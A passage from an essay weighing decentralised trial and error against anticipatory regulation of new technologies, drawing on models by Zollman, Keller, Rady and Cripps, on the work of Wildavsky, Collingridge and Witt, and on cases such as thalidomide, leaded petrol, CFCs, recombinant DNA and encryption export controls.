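About 30,000 uses, rather than a million, are enough for a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one injury of this kind, and they would cause about three injuries instead of 100. One injury may not be enough to identify the cause, so a cautious seller would want more than one report, but starting on a small scale and collecting reports before expanding should still lead to fewer injuries. This approach doesn't work for a harm that takes ten years to appear, because the million uses may well have happened by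 then.

### Agreeing too soon

Pooling may have its own drawback, which philosophers of science have studied with computer simulations. *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (Zollman, 2007) found that a group of scientists is sometimes more reliable when its members know less about one another's results. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) explains the model with an example about doctors. Each doctor can prescribe an old drug, known to work half the time, or a new one. The new drug works 50.1 per cent of the time, but the doctors know only that the figure is either 50.1 or 49.9.

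In every round, each doctor gives 1,000 patients whichever drug she thinks is better. She then updates her opinion by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for adjusting a probability to new evidence, using her own results and those of the colleagues she is in touch with. If all the doctors share their results with one another, they agree faster, but more often on the worse drug. If the new drug has an unlucky run, they all see the results at once and give it up. Nobody uses it after that, so no new evidence can appear to change their minds.

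If the doctors are arranged in a ring, where each hears only from her two neighbours, some never hear about the unlucky run and keep prescribing the new drug. In time, the others return to it after seeing their results. The group benefits from what Zollman calls transient diversity, in which its members disagree for a while and then stop. He later showed that stubbornness works as well as isolation, because doctors with extreme opinions take longer to give them up. But if the doctors are both stubborn and isolated, they may never agree.

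In this model, the lasting mistake is to abandon something good. If the new drug were worse than the old one, the doctors who kept using it would collect evidence against it until they stopped. A nationwide ban after an early accident could be the same mistake, since it would end the use that might have shown the accident to be a fluke. Defenders of decentralised experimentation could make more of this than they do, but they would have to add that the simulation measures only what the doctors end up believing, not how many patients did badly along the way.

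The history of stomach ulcers shows how this might happen. In 1954 an American gastroenterologist named Palmer examined biopsies from more than 1,000 patients and concluded that bacteria could not live in the human stomach. He had used a stain that doesn't show the relevant bacterium well. On the usual account, most researchers then dropped the idea that bacteria cause ulcers. A Greek doctor, John Lykoudis, treated ulcer patients with antibiotics from 1958, apparently with great success, but he couldn't get his results published and the authorities eventually fined him. Robin Warren, who used a different stain, saw the bacteria in 1979, and he and Barry Marshall won a Nobel Prize in 2005 for showing that they cause most ulcers. *Rethinking the History of peptic ulcer disease* (Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann, 2021) re-examines this history and how far it bears on the network models, so the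 usual account may be too tidy.

Zollman's result is rather narrow. When Rosenstock and colleagues reran the simulation with other numbers, the benefit of isolation shrank quickly. With ten doctors and a new drug that works 51 per cent of the time instead of 50.1, the ring beats full communication by less than two percentage points, and at 52.5 per cent there is no difference. Large groups also gain little from isolation. With 100 doctors and the original drug, the ring reaches the right answer in every run and full communication in 99.12 per cent of runs, but the ring takes 1,977 rounds on average, compared with 20 for full communication. Rosenstock and colleagues never found full communication more accurate than the ring in this model, only equally accurate and much faster.

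Isolation therefore helps only where the evidence is thin and the options are nearly equal. Many rare harms meet both conditions, since it is hard to tell a product that injures one user in 10,000 from one that injures two. A defender of separate trials could fairly argue that such dangers are among the few cases where Zollman's effect is real.

Even there, Rosenstock and colleagues think hiding results is a poor remedy. It would be better for everyone to see all the data while some people keep testing the less popular option, or for the group to demand more evidence before settling the matter. They also mention a model by Bennett Holman and Justin Bruner, who added agents that only want to win the others over to their own view. Well-connected groups did better in that model. It is probably the closest of these models to a dispute about a dangerous product, because at least one party to such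 a dispute usually has something to sell.

Diversity in methods also matters, because scientists who all run the same tests may miss what other tests would have shown, as Palmer did when his stain failed to show the bacteria. Wu and O'Connor make this point in *How should we promote transient diversity in science?* (2023), but they also warn that whatever keeps scientists apart can delay agreement on a theory that works. The delay does more harm when a product is dangerous, because people go on using it while the experts disagree. It seems sensible to share the reports widely and leave people free to run different tests on what the reports suggest.

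### Waiting for someone else to go first

Economists who study strategic experimentation assume that people hold back from risky trials to let others go first, which Zollman's doctors never do with the new drug. Patrick Bolton and Christopher Harris published the classic model in 1999, and Godfrey Keller, Sven Rady and Martin Cripps published a simpler one in 2005. In both, several players choose repeatedly between a safe option and a risky one of unknown quality, and everyone sees all the results. Whoever tries the risky option may get a poor result, while the others learn from the trial without taking that risk, so the players experiment too little.

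Some numbers show how serious this can be in the 2005 model. Ten firms can use an old method that earns each of them 1 a year, or a new one. The new method either works for everyone or for no one. If it works it earns 2 a year on average, in occasional large successes, and a firm using it waits ten years on average for the first. If it doesn't work it earns nothing. One success anywhere proves that it works. The firms value income a year from now at about 10 per cent less than income today. As time passes without a success, they become more pessimistic, and at some point they should give up. For a group of n firms that act as one, the right moment comes when the probability that the method works has fallen to

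1/(n + 2).

A single firm should therefore stop at one third, while ten firms acting together should continue until one twelfth, because all ten learn from each trial. But if the ten firms each act in their own interest and all behave alike, they also stop at one third.

If the ten selfish firms start out thinking the new method has an even chance of working, they run at most about seven firm-years of trials between them. One firm alone would run as many, so adding independent firms does not automatically add trials. If the ten cooperated, they would run up to 24 firm-years. When the method does work, the selfish firms give up on it half the time, and the cooperating firms only one time in eleven.

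The full results are less gloomy than this example. Keller, Rady and Cripps also found equilibria in which the firms take turns and learn more. Bolton and Harris found an encouragement effect, in which a player may experiment a bit more because good results will lead others to experiment too, and she will learn from their trials. Outside the models, inventors also have a reason not to wait, because they can patent their inventions or get to market first.

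These rewards mostly go to people who discover something useful. A firm that finds a new use for its product can sell the product for that use. But if it finds that a whole class of products causes cancer, it has paid for research that helps its rivals' customers, and it will probably lose some of its own. Free-riding is therefore likely to be worse for discoveries about danger than for others.

The models assume that players bear all the costs of their own trials. When some of those costs fall on others, a seller may put a product on sale too readily and investigate it too little. A rule that delays the sale addresses the first problem, but not the second unless somebody also pays for the investigation. Publicly funding tests, or requiring sellers to do them, would address the second directly. So would pooling reports, which firms have little reason to share voluntarily.

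### When the surprise is a harm

The economist Ulrich Witt accepts that nobody can foresee the results of competition and uses this to argue against Hayek. In *Competition as an Ambiguous Discovery Procedure* (2013), he argues that if innovation has unpredictable consequences, some of them will be bad, so nobody is entitled to assume that the results of free markets serve the common good. Witt's 2011 working paper of the same title sets out the argument in detail. Hayek's lecture deals with competition over prices and costs, which reveals who can currently supply what to whom, and explicitly leaves aside the part competition plays in technical progress. Witt thinks the problem lies in technical progress, because a genuinely new material or technology can do damage of a kind that nobody has seen before.

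His main example is chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, a family of cheap and versatile gases that manufacturers used in refrigerators, fire extinguishers and hair spray. Only years after they had spread around the world did it emerge that they were destroying the ozone layer. Economists usually recommend a tax or a tradable permit for pollution, or a bargain between the polluter and the victims, but all of these require someone to know about the harm. As Witt puts it, "what cannot be predicted cannot be taxed, traded, or prohibited". (He means major novelties. A new colour of refrigerator raises no such problem.)

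Witt thinks this creates a dilemma for Hayekian liberals, who want innovators to be free to act on their own judgement but also want other people to be safe from damage they never agreed to. If innovators may always go ahead, some of these people will suffer. Protecting them strictly would mean banning every major innovation, since any of them might turn out like CFCs. Nobody can weigh innovators' freedom against other people's safety in advance, because that would require knowing what the harm will be.

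Hayek's lecture gives the best reply. He says it is unfair to judge the market "from the top down", against an ideal that no known method can reach, and that people should compare it with what the other available methods would achieve. When CFCs came on the market around 1930, officials could not have banned them for damaging the ozone layer, because they didn't know about the damage either. A ban on everything new would have prevented it, but would also have kept people using older refrigerants, several of which were poisonous or flammable. People who forbid an innovation are just as ignorant as the innovator, because they don't know what benefits they are giving up.

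This is a good reply to anyone who thinks central foresight would have done better, but it gives much less support to the Discovery premise. People used hair spray billions of times, and even a complete record of customer complaints would not have mentioned the ozone layer. The warning came in 1974 from two chemists, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, who worked out the danger from the chemistry of the gas. Science is also decentralised, but it finds things out differently from a market, as Hayek's own lecture says. Variety among the sellers didn't help either, because they were all releasing the same gases into the same atmosphere. The reply is strongest for harms that stay local and appear quickly, because people can then switch to something else, and weakest for slow, shared harms, with trials that risk catastrophe as the extreme case.

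Witt would leave the decision to voters. Some electorates will accept more unknown risk than others in return for growth, and he reads the rise of green parties as a sign that many have become less willing to accept it. He doesn't suggest that voters or officials can foresee the unknown harm any better than the innovator can, so he disagrees with Hayek mainly about who should decide when nobody can foresee it.

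## Preventing harm in advance or recovering from it

People can prepare for harms they can't foresee, for instance by saving money or training a fire brigade. Aaron Wildavsky wanted governments to put more effort into such general preparation and less into preventing particular dangers. He set out the idea on 1 April 1979, four days after a nuclear reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania overheated and released radioactive gas. He had recently published the article "No Risk Is the Highest Risk of All". In *Trial Without Error* (1979), a letter to the editor of *American Scientist*, he denied that the accident had proved him wrong.

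Wildavsky thought opponents of nuclear power wanted to replace trial and error with a rule that nobody may try anything without a guarantee against error. Nobody can give that guarantee for something new, so the rule would stop all new activities. He said the steam engine would never have passed. He also argued that the rule would make people less safe. First models are rarely reliable, and engineers remove the faults as they gain experience. With fewer trials, they would learn from fewer mistakes, so more faults would remain in the equipment people keep using.

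In a less familiar argument in the letter, Wildavsky questions adding caution to a finished risk assessment. An assessor who weighs each outcome by its probability and severity has already given disasters extra weight, so Wildavsky suspects that anyone who then says "let's be conservative" is bringing back a policy they preferred from the start. His suspicion is fair if the probabilities are reliable. But if the assessor has largely guessed them, as often happens with a new technology, a safety margin is a reasonable response to the chance that the guesses are wrong.

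In this letter, Wildavsky argued for a balance between anticipation and resilience, because leaving everything to resilience would overload people's capacity to respond. He would guard in advance against only the most likely or most serious dangers. He feared that if governments demanded more than that, small firms could no longer compete, and a few large organisations would be left doing things in much the same way. Accidents might become rarer, but an unexpected one would be more likely to be catastrophic, because everyone would respond in the same wrong way and would already have spent the money needed for recovery. He therefore favoured a variety of energy sources, and said he would want to limit nuclear power if it looked likely to dominate the industry, which would mean restricting a technology before it had done any harm.

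### What each strategy requires

In an article for Econlib, an economics website, Aaron and Adam Wildavsky list three things people must know before anticipation can work: what kind of harm to expect, how probable it is, and whether an effective remedy exists. To keep drinking water safe, for example, city officials must know what might contaminate it, how likely that is, and whether there is a treatment that doesn't create a worse problem. The Wildavskys think people often can't meet these requirements. Resilience takes much less prediction but more resources, such as wealth, knowledge, energy, communications and organisation, which people can use for whatever an emergency requires. An ambulance service, for instance, can help after a flood or a train crash without anyone having to predict which will happen.

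Suppose a city can think of 100 dangers. Each has a 1 per cent chance of happening this year, would do £1 million of damage and would cost £50,000 to prevent. Preventing them all would cost £5 million and avoid £1 million of damage on average. An emergency service that costs £200,000 and halves the damage from whatever happens would avoid £500,000 of damage on average. It might also help with a danger that wasn't on the list.

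On the same figures, anticipation is better when a danger is likely or very damaging. Preventing a danger is worth the money once its probability exceeds 5 per cent, so a city with good forecasts should prevent the likely ones. If one of the dangers would do £100 million of damage, preventing it is worthwhile even at 1 per cent, because £50,000 then avoids an average loss of £1 million. Wildavsky makes an exception for such cases, the most likely and most dangerous evils. But the city needs to know the figures to identify them.

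Resilience also requires more knowledge than the Wildavskys' contrast suggests. Even without a forecast, someone has to notice the harm and find its cause. More ambulances would not have helped with CFCs, where this took more than 40 years.

### Why the risky thing may be the safe one

Wildavsky's main work on the subject is *Searching for Safety* (1988). In his review essay *Hazards, Risks, and Enterprise* (1990), the sociologist James Short quotes one of its principles, that safety and harm "are intertwined in the same acts and objects". Chlorine in tap water, for example, kills the bacteria that cause typhoid but also forms chloroform, a weak carcinogen. According to Econlib, an American is less likely to get cancer from tap water than to be killed by lightning, whereas typhoid killed about 27 in every 100,000 Americans a year at the start of the twentieth century. A regulator who asked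 only whether chlorine could cause cancer might ban it and bring typhoid back.

Banning one risk can also push people towards another. In "When Safety Becomes Dangerous", his review of the book for *Reason*, Walter Olson writes that people burn more coal if a government blocks nuclear power, and that more people drive if needless precautions make flying more expensive.

Wildavsky went much further and inferred that the safety benefits of new things must outweigh their dangers, because society keeps getting safer even as new hazards arrive. Short thinks this goes too far. Many "new" hazards existed for years before scientists discovered them, and people live longer partly because governments monitor public health and act on such discoveries. Even if new technologies make people safer on the whole, it also doesn't follow that any particular one does, or that people would have been worse off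 without the most dangerous few.

He also believed that richer societies are safer. In *Richer is Safer* (1980) he pointed out that between 1870 and 1970 almost every increase in wealth and industrialisation came with an increase in safety from accidents and disease. Richer people eat better, live in sounder houses and see doctors more often. An expensive safety rule may therefore kill people by making them poorer. On this view, a rule should have to save more people than it kills, as the Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Risks in the Modern World* puts it.

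Whether a rule saves more lives than it takes depends on how much lost income leads to one death. If the figure is $20 million, a rule that costs $50 million for each life it saves would cause two and a half deaths for every life it saved. If the figure is $200 million, the same rule would save four lives for every death it caused. The lawyer Peter Huber calculated that a 15 per cent rise in income reduces the risks facing a 45-year-old factory worker about as much as removing every hazard from his workplace. Such comparisons are hard to trust completely because illness also makes people poorer.

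Rich countries have also spent some of their wealth on anticipation. Typhoid deaths in the United States had fallen to 0.2 in every 100,000 people by the late 1940s, in large part because cities filtered and chlorinated their water. Wealth paid for the waterworks, but officials had to foresee the disease and choose a remedy. The fall in deaths therefore supports Wildavsky's claim that richer is safer, but lends little support to his case for resilience over anticipation.

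### When Wildavsky would prevent harm

According to Short, Wildavsky's *Searching for Safety* bases the choice between anticipation and resilience on how well people can predict a change and how well they know what to do about it. Wildavsky recommends anticipation when they can predict the change and know how to respond, mostly resilience with some anticipation when only one of these is true, and resilience when neither is. Typhoid clearly met the conditions for anticipation, but Wildavsky thought few of the dangers in the science and technology disputes he cared about did.

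The test is hard to apply because its result depends on how precisely one describes the event. Nobody can predict the date of the next large earthquake in Tokyo, but seismologists are confident that one will come, and engineers know how to make buildings that withstand it. As a pattern prediction, in Hayek's sense, the earthquake is highly predictable, and strengthening buildings in advance clearly makes sense.

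The test also leaves out the size of the harm. The 1979 letter makes an exception for the most dangerous evils, and according to the publisher's summary of *Searching for Safety*, Wildavsky accepted that society should sometimes try to prevent large-scale harm. These two limits conflict when experts understand a danger badly but it might be enormous, because the danger fails the test of knowledge but is large enough to fall under the exception. People who quote Wildavsky against regulation usually have the limit on knowledge in mind, while people who fear catastrophe are relying on the exception for large harms.

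### When prevention makes the next disaster worse

In *Witches, Floods, and Wonder Drugs* (1980), the ecologist William Clark had already given another reason to distrust prevention. In several of his cases, years of successful prevention made the eventual failure worse. The United States spent heavily on reservoirs and levees in the mid-twentieth century. Ordinary floods became rarer, so people settled on former farmland that now looked safe. By 1960 flood damage was rising along with spending on flood control, because an exceptional flood now hit densely settled land.

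Something similar happened in the forests of New Brunswick, Canada. An insect called the spruce budworm used to break out every 30 years or more, killing many of the older conifers. Each outbreak ended when the insects ran out of food, and a young forest grew back. In the 1950s managers stopped an outbreak with insecticide, which saved the old trees but also preserved the conditions for another outbreak. By the time Clark wrote, the insect had spread through the whole province, and the managers had to keep spraying to prevent an epidemic.

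Clark wanted "soft-fail" policies, which do limited damage when they go wrong. On a flood plain, that might mean raising houses and practising evacuation as well as building a levee. He thought the basic question was how to improve people's ability to take risks, since surprises were unavoidable.

These cases count against relying on prevention, but they don't show that separate decisions work better. Thousands of people can independently make the same mistake when each sees only the immediate gain. Families decided for themselves to move onto the flood plains. American farmers, also deciding for themselves, used over ten times as much insecticide in 1974 as in 1947, while the share of their crops lost to insects doubled. Clark grants that changes in farming methods explain some of the losses.

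Clark nevertheless wanted more decisions made locally, and for some medicines by individual patients. Different places would try different rules, and the central government would become a "broker of information" that compared the results. Rare harms require a similar pooling of reports. He allowed that national rules might be justified where someone could work out the best rule in advance, or where local risk-taking would have unbearable effects nationwide. He suggested regional rules for air pollution.

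### Too early to know, too late to change

The Collingridge dilemma, which the British scholar David Collingridge described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), explains why governments so often seem to act at the wrong time. While a technology is new, people can change it easily but don't know enough about its effects to say what to change. Once they know, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, 2018, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). Los Angeles could easily have restricted cars in 1905, but nobody knew then that sunlight turns their exhaust into smog. By the time a scientist established this in the 1950s, much of the city depended on driving.

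Opponents of early regulation have good reason to quote the first half of the dilemma, but the second half is just as awkward for a policy of dealing with harms as they appear. Thierer himself, in Technology Liberation Front's *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma, Technological Determinism* (2018), describes the dilemma as the difficulty of getting genies back into their bottles. This weakens the Recovery premise, because by the time people notice an error, factories, jobs and habits may depend on the technology, and its owners will have money to spend on defending it. (Rules acquire defenders too, so an early rule that turns out to be useless may be hard to repeal.)

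Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and Educational Technology*, presents the dilemma as a formal argument: a technology is at either an early or a late stage, and each stage poses a problem. This argument has a gap, because a technology may spend years between the two stages, when a few thousand people use it and nobody yet depends on it. A gradual release lengthens that period, but this helps only if the harm appears before the period ends.

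Collingridge recommended choosing technologies that are cheap to correct. Suppose a new power station has 20 possible faults, and there is a 10 per cent chance that one of them will prove serious. Fixing all 20 at the design stage would cost £20 million, at £1 million each. Waiting to fix the serious one would cost £50 million if it appeared, or £5 million on average. If the designers could spend an extra £2 million to cut the cost of a later fix to £5 million, the average bill, including that £2 million, would fall to £2.5 million, and they would not need to predict which fault would prove serious.

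Collingridge therefore preferred small units, short construction times and low fixed costs, and wanted society to keep several technologies in use so that it could drop one. His examples of inflexible technology included nuclear power stations and the American space shuttle. This advice has much in common with Wildavsky's, but Collingridge did not expect competition to produce flexibility. Genus and Stirling report his view that competitors may all concentrate on improving the same technology and stop looking for alternatives. Permissionless innovation also gives nobody a veto in advance, while Collingridge thought that trial and error needs coordination between groups that share power, "each having a veto".

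Later experience suggests that the dilemma is real but more severe in some cases than others. *Social Control of Technological Risks* reviews about four decades of that experience and concludes that new technologies often do harm in familiar ways, such as by emitting a pollutant that scientists already understand. Regulators then know enough to act early, even if politics delays them. Where nobody had known of the mechanism, as with smog and CFCs, control was slower and more contentious. Control is also hard when the danger depends on how people respond to a technology, or when a single name covers many loosely related capabilities, as the article argues "artificial intelligence" does. For regulators, then, whether a product might harm people in a new way matters more than whether the product itself is new.

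### Doubts about the market, and a middle way

Wildavsky relied on markets to run the trials and correct the errors. In *Social Strategy and Tactics in the Search for Safety*, Rothenberg (1993) examines that reliance, the link between wealth and health, and how Wildavsky adds up gains and losses across different people. Rothenberg is sceptical that less regulation and a freer market would increase safety.

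Short shares two of these doubts. Market trial and error makes products safer only if firms gain in the short term by finding and correcting their mistakes, and he says empirical studies have rarely supported this assumption. He considers governments no more reliable. In 1981 an electrical fire in a New York State office building in Binghamton spread toxic soot throughout the building. The soot would have stayed in one room if the state had not exempted itself from its own fire code, which required certain ventilation shafts to be sealed.

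Short's other doubt concerns fairness. Wildavsky had a "rule of sacrifice", under which the parts of a system must face risks if the whole is to remain stable. This is easy to accept when the parts are firms that may go bankrupt, since their owners chose the risk and hoped to profit from it, but much harder when they are people living next to a factory. These people are harmed by the factory's errors while others get most of the benefit of what is learned, so their complaint stands even if society as a whole is better off.

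Lawsuits are one way to make firms pay for their mistakes. Wildavsky liked the older American law of negligence because courts acted after an injury and fitted the remedy to the case. He thought strict liability, which makes firms pay even if they weren't careless, had turned the courts into another form of advance regulation and led firms to withhold useful products. In reply, Short argues that the older law tolerated a good deal of callousness in the nineteenth century, and that lawsuits still do little to deter harms that take years to appear.

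Joseph Morone and Edward Woodhouse proposed a middle way in *Averting Catastrophe* (1986), two years before Wildavsky's book. They studied toxic chemicals, nuclear power, genetic engineering, the ozone layer and the greenhouse effect, and defended a regulated form of trial and error. Regulators would begin with precautions strict enough to contain a bad surprise, have the most worrying risks tested first, and monitor what happens once people use the technology. They would then relax or tighten the precautions according to what they learned.

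Morone and Woodhouse's plan requires less foresight than a full forecast of a technology's effects, because the first precautions only have to limit the damage. But regulators must still know roughly how a technology could go badly wrong, since a precaution against the wrong danger gives them little extra time. They must also be willing to relax rules that prove unnecessary, which Wildavsky would have doubted. His objection is strongest where the initial precautions are so expensive that nobody runs the trials. If the precautions only slow the trials down, the plan keeps most of the learning he wanted.

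### A difference of kind or degree

Many precautions belong to both strategies, and for a society as a whole the choice between them is one of degree. The anthropologist Mary Douglas, who had earlier written a book with Wildavsky, argued that institutions that anticipate disasters help make a population resilient. Lodge (2009) describes a government preparing for natural disasters as deciding on "levels" of anticipation, such as how extensive its defences should be, alongside its plans for the aftermath.

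Money spent on a levee is no help in an earthquake, while money spent on an ambulance service helps after both floods and earthquakes. The more a precaution depends on a particular forecast, the more its builders lose if the forecast is wrong. Wildavsky was right about this, and it is a good reason to keep some money back for surprises.

He was less convincing when he tied resilience to decentralised trial and error and anticipation to centralised regulation. A national disaster fund is centralised but serves resilience, and a parent who locks the medicine cupboard anticipates a danger without instruction from a regulator. An argument about the limits of prediction therefore only partly supports the Comparison premise, which is about who decides. A central authority can also serve resilience by making rules in advance. For example, a law that requires car makers to keep records of their buyers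 lets them recall a model when a fault appears, even if legislators didn't foresee the fault.

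## How foresight and trial and error have performed in the past

The Comparison premise is the factual claim that a central authority foresees less than many separate actors find out, and corrects itself more slowly. Both sides of the argument usually describe their favourite cases in a single sentence. Described in more detail, most of these cases fit neither side well, partly because the people who found the danger were often neither selling the product nor regulating it.

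### Thalidomide and the 1962 drug law

The West German company Grünenthal began selling the sedative thalidomide in 1957, and women in dozens of countries took it for morning sickness. West Germany did not require approval for new drugs. Widukind Lenz, a Hamburg paediatrician, asked the mothers of babies born with stunted or missing limbs what they had taken, and in November 1961 he told Grünenthal that thalidomide was probably why there were so many such births. William McBride, an obstetrician in Sydney, had independently come to suspect the drug. Grünenthal withdrew it within a fortnight of Lenz's warning. The usual estimate is that thalidomide injured about 10,000 children, many of whom died young.

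Nobody directed Lenz or McBride to look for a cause. They could find it because the injury was normally so rare that a handful of cases in one city looked strange. If thalidomide had slightly raised the rate of a common defect instead, Lenz probably would not have noticed.

In the United States, Frances Kelsey of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) received the application to sell thalidomide in September 1960. She thought the evidence was poor and kept asking for more, first about nerve damage in long-term users and later about safety in pregnancy. She was still asking when the news came from Germany. Meanwhile, the American manufacturer had given the drug to more than 1,000 doctors to try on patients, as the law allowed, and some American children were injured too.

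Kelsey did not predict the deformities. An article in *Regulation* (Cato Institute, 2024) argues that the FDA would probably have approved thalidomide in the end, and quotes two drug researchers who think it could have passed even the stricter tests required by the law that followed. That may be right, but the delay still protected Americans, because the drug's use in Germany revealed the danger in the meantime. Waiting is most useful when others are already using the technology. If every country had waited, the drug would have hurt nobody, but its danger would have stayed unknown unless someone had tested it on pregnant animals of a susceptible species.

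Congress responded with the drug amendments of 1962. Until then, the FDA had up to 180 days to object that a company had not shown a new drug to be safe. The amendments removed the deadline, required companies to prove that a drug was effective as well as safe, and let the agency stop clinical trials. In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, the economist Peltzman (1973) tried to estimate the losses this caused. Companies introduced an average of 41.5 entirely new drugs a year from 1951 to 1962, and 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970.

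The number of new drugs might have fallen anyway, so Peltzman estimated what would have happened without the amendments. Using data from 1948 to 1962, he fitted an equation that predicts the number of new drugs each year from the number of prescriptions sold, spending on doctors, and the number of drugs that companies had already developed. It predicts about 41 new drugs a year after 1962, so he attributed the whole drop to the amendments.

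He then valued the missing drugs by their consumer surplus, the difference between what buyers would have been willing to pay and what they would have paid. The loss came to $300–400 million a year. Keeping useless drugs off the market saved $139 million a year on pessimistic assumptions about how doctors prescribe, or $56 million if doctors gradually stop prescribing drugs that don't work. After also allowing for weaker price competition, Peltzman compared the net loss to a 5 to 10 per cent tax on all the medicines Americans bought.

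He also used the American Medical Association's evaluations to pick out 16 drugs introduced in 1960–62 that either had doubtful effects or were no better than something cheaper. Their market share fell by about 13 per cent a year. Doctors were evidently learning from experience, but at that rate the drugs would still have had two-thirds of their original share after three years.

The same evaluations suggest that the law did some good. Of the drugs from 1960–62 that the association had assessed, 20 per cent were in this doubtful group, compared with just under 10 per cent of those from 1964–70. Peltzman did not accept this as a real decline, because a difference that large would arise by chance about 7 per cent of the time. That calls for caution, but it does not show that the law made no difference to quality.

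Critics mainly disputed the cause of the drop. The FDA argued that chemists had already made the easy discoveries. In 1978 Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Glenn Thomas found that the number of new drugs per dollar of research had fallen about sixfold in the United States during the 1960s and about threefold in Britain. Something other than American law therefore probably contributed, though the larger American fall suggests that the law also had a considerable effect.

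Peltzman's estimate also leaves out safety. He says his method is "inadequate when applied to unusually harmful or beneficial drugs", so it cannot show whether the law prevented another thalidomide or a cure for some fatal disease. Charles Hooper and David Henderson, quoted in Econlib's *Two Thalidomide Disasters*, go much further and call the law a worse disaster than the drug, because people died for lack of medicines that nobody developed. They may be right, but showing it would require a count of deaths that Peltzman didn't attempt.

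Britain released drugs sooner than the United States and relied more on monitoring patients afterwards. Clark reports that most studies comparing the two countries favoured the British approach and found that American caution was expensive and made drugs no safer, although he warns that their methods had problems. This is good evidence against long testing before release. It is weaker evidence for decentralisation, because the British collected doctors' reports in one place.

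### Leaded petrol and the ozone layer

Thomas Midgley, an engineer at General Motors, was responsible for two of the best-known cases. In 1921 he found that a lead compound stopped car engines from knocking, and leaded petrol went on sale in 1923. Doctors had known for centuries that lead was poisonous. In 1924 five workers at a New Jersey plant that made the additive died of lead poisoning, and several cities and states banned the fuel. Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, predicted that the lead in exhaust would harm people so gradually that nearly everyone would be using the fuel before the public noticed.

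The makers of leaded petrol suspended sales in 1925 while a committee appointed by the Surgeon General investigated. The committee had a few months to examine drivers and garage workers. It found no good grounds for a ban, but warned that wider use over a longer period might give a different result. It asked for further research, most of which the government left to industry-funded scientists.

For the next 40 years, people burned leaded petrol all over the world and learned almost nothing about its effects on health. A driver can hear an engine knock, but cannot tell that lead has made a child living beside the road a little slower at school. In 1965 the geochemist Clair Patterson argued that Americans carried far more lead in their bodies than was natural. In 1979 the psychiatrist Herbert Needleman reported that children with more lead in their teeth did worse on intelligence tests.

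The American government began to limit lead in petrol in 1973, partly because it ruined the catalytic converters that new cars needed to control other pollutants. Between 1976 and 1980 the average American's blood lead fell by more than a third, closely following the decline in leaded petrol. The United States banned leaded petrol for ordinary cars in 1996, and in 2021 Algeria became the last country to stop selling it.

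Officials missed an early chance to act on Henderson's forecast, which was correct and public, when they had temporary control of the market. The case is evidence against trusting a regulator to act on a warning, and stronger evidence against expecting users to discover this kind of harm.

Midgley also led the team that developed chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) as safe refrigerants. In the early 1970s the British scientist James Lovelock measured CFCs in the air far out at sea, and wrote that they presented no conceivable hazard. Sherwood Rowland wondered where the CFCs eventually went. In 1974 he and Mario Molina calculated that they would rise into the stratosphere, where sunlight would break them up and release chlorine. They also calculated that each chlorine atom could destroy many thousands of molecules of ozone, which blocks much of the sun's ultraviolet light.

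Many Americans stopped buying aerosol sprays before anyone had observed damage to the ozone layer. The United States banned most of these sprays in 1978, while manufacturers complained that the government was acting on an untested theory. In 1985 three scientists from the British Antarctic Survey reported that a large part of the ozone above their station disappeared each spring. Two years later governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to halve production of chlorofluorocarbons, and they later agreed to phase it out. Slides from the Collaborative on Health and the Environment (2013) cite a United Nations estimate that action from 1987 avoided 20 million skin cancers and 130 million cataracts.

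Molina and Rowland's warning that CFCs would damage the ozone layer is probably the best example of foresight about a technology, though it was limited. They expected the layer to thin slowly and did not predict the Antarctic hole, which depends on reactions in polar clouds that chemists worked out only afterwards. In Hayek's terms, they had made a pattern prediction, and it was enough to act on. They were university chemists with no authority over anyone, and governments had to correct the problem because a household that gave up hair spray did almost nothing for the ozone above it.

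### Precautions that governments relaxed

In the early 1970s biologists learned to move genes from one organism to another, a technique called recombinant DNA. Some worried that a common gut bacterium might escape from a laboratory carrying genes from a tumour virus. In 1974 a group led by Paul Berg asked colleagues to suspend certain experiments. In February 1975 about 140 people, mostly scientists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could resume under precautions that matched its estimated danger. Precautions for the riskier experiments included sealed laboratories and bacteria too weak to survive outside them.

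In 1976 the National Institutes of Health turned this advice into rules for the researchers it funded. Its own scientists then tested the fear by putting the DNA of a mouse tumour virus into laboratory bacteria and giving the bacteria to mice, which almost never became infected. The agency relaxed the rules substantially from 1979 and again in the early 1980s. Before then, the rules had inconvenienced researchers such as Walter Gilbert's Harvard team, which in 1978 had to go to a British germ-warfare laboratory to try to clone the human insulin gene.

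This is close to the regulated trial and error that Morone and Woodhouse recommend. It worked because the feared danger was cheap to test, and because the people under the rules were also the experts, who had every reason to run the tests and to object if the results were ignored. Their interest could also have biased them. Clark, writing in 1980, compared scientists' reaction to the debate with the outrage he imagined the Church would have felt if anyone had accused its own clergy of witchcraft. No accident has since shown that the rules were relaxed too far, but the lack of one cannot show how likely an accident seemed in 1975.

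The encryption controls took longer to remove, and outsiders did more to remove them. For most of the 1990s the American government treated strong encryption as a weapon, and companies could freely export only products with short keys, typically of 40 bits. A 40-bit key has about a trillion possible values. In 1995 the French student Damien Doligez used about 120 computers to search through them, and read a message from the export version of Netscape's web browser in eight days.

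The US government once limited exports of strong encryption because officials feared that criminals and foreign governments would use it to hide their messages. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan describe how the government also proposed a guaranteed way into encrypted communications and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released encryption software. Court rulings and executive action eventually undid these restrictions, and the government dropped the main export limits in 2000. Encryption went on to protect online banking and shopping. The old rules were still doing damage in 2015, when researchers found that attackers could trick many websites into using the weak keys once required for exports.

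Kapoor and Narayanan take the episode as a warning against extraordinary government intervention in new technologies. It supports their view in one respect, because officials greatly underestimated how much ordinary people would need strong encryption. But the officials' forecast was not false, since criminals do use encryption. The amount of intelligence the United States lost is secret, so nobody outside the government can fully compare the harms and benefits.

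### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

Any single case can be countered with another, so a count would help. The European Environment Agency has published two collections of case histories. The first, *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001), edited by Harremoës, Gee and colleagues, contains 14 cases in which people ignored a warning that proved correct. The editors had asked industry for examples of needless precaution and received none they thought suitable.

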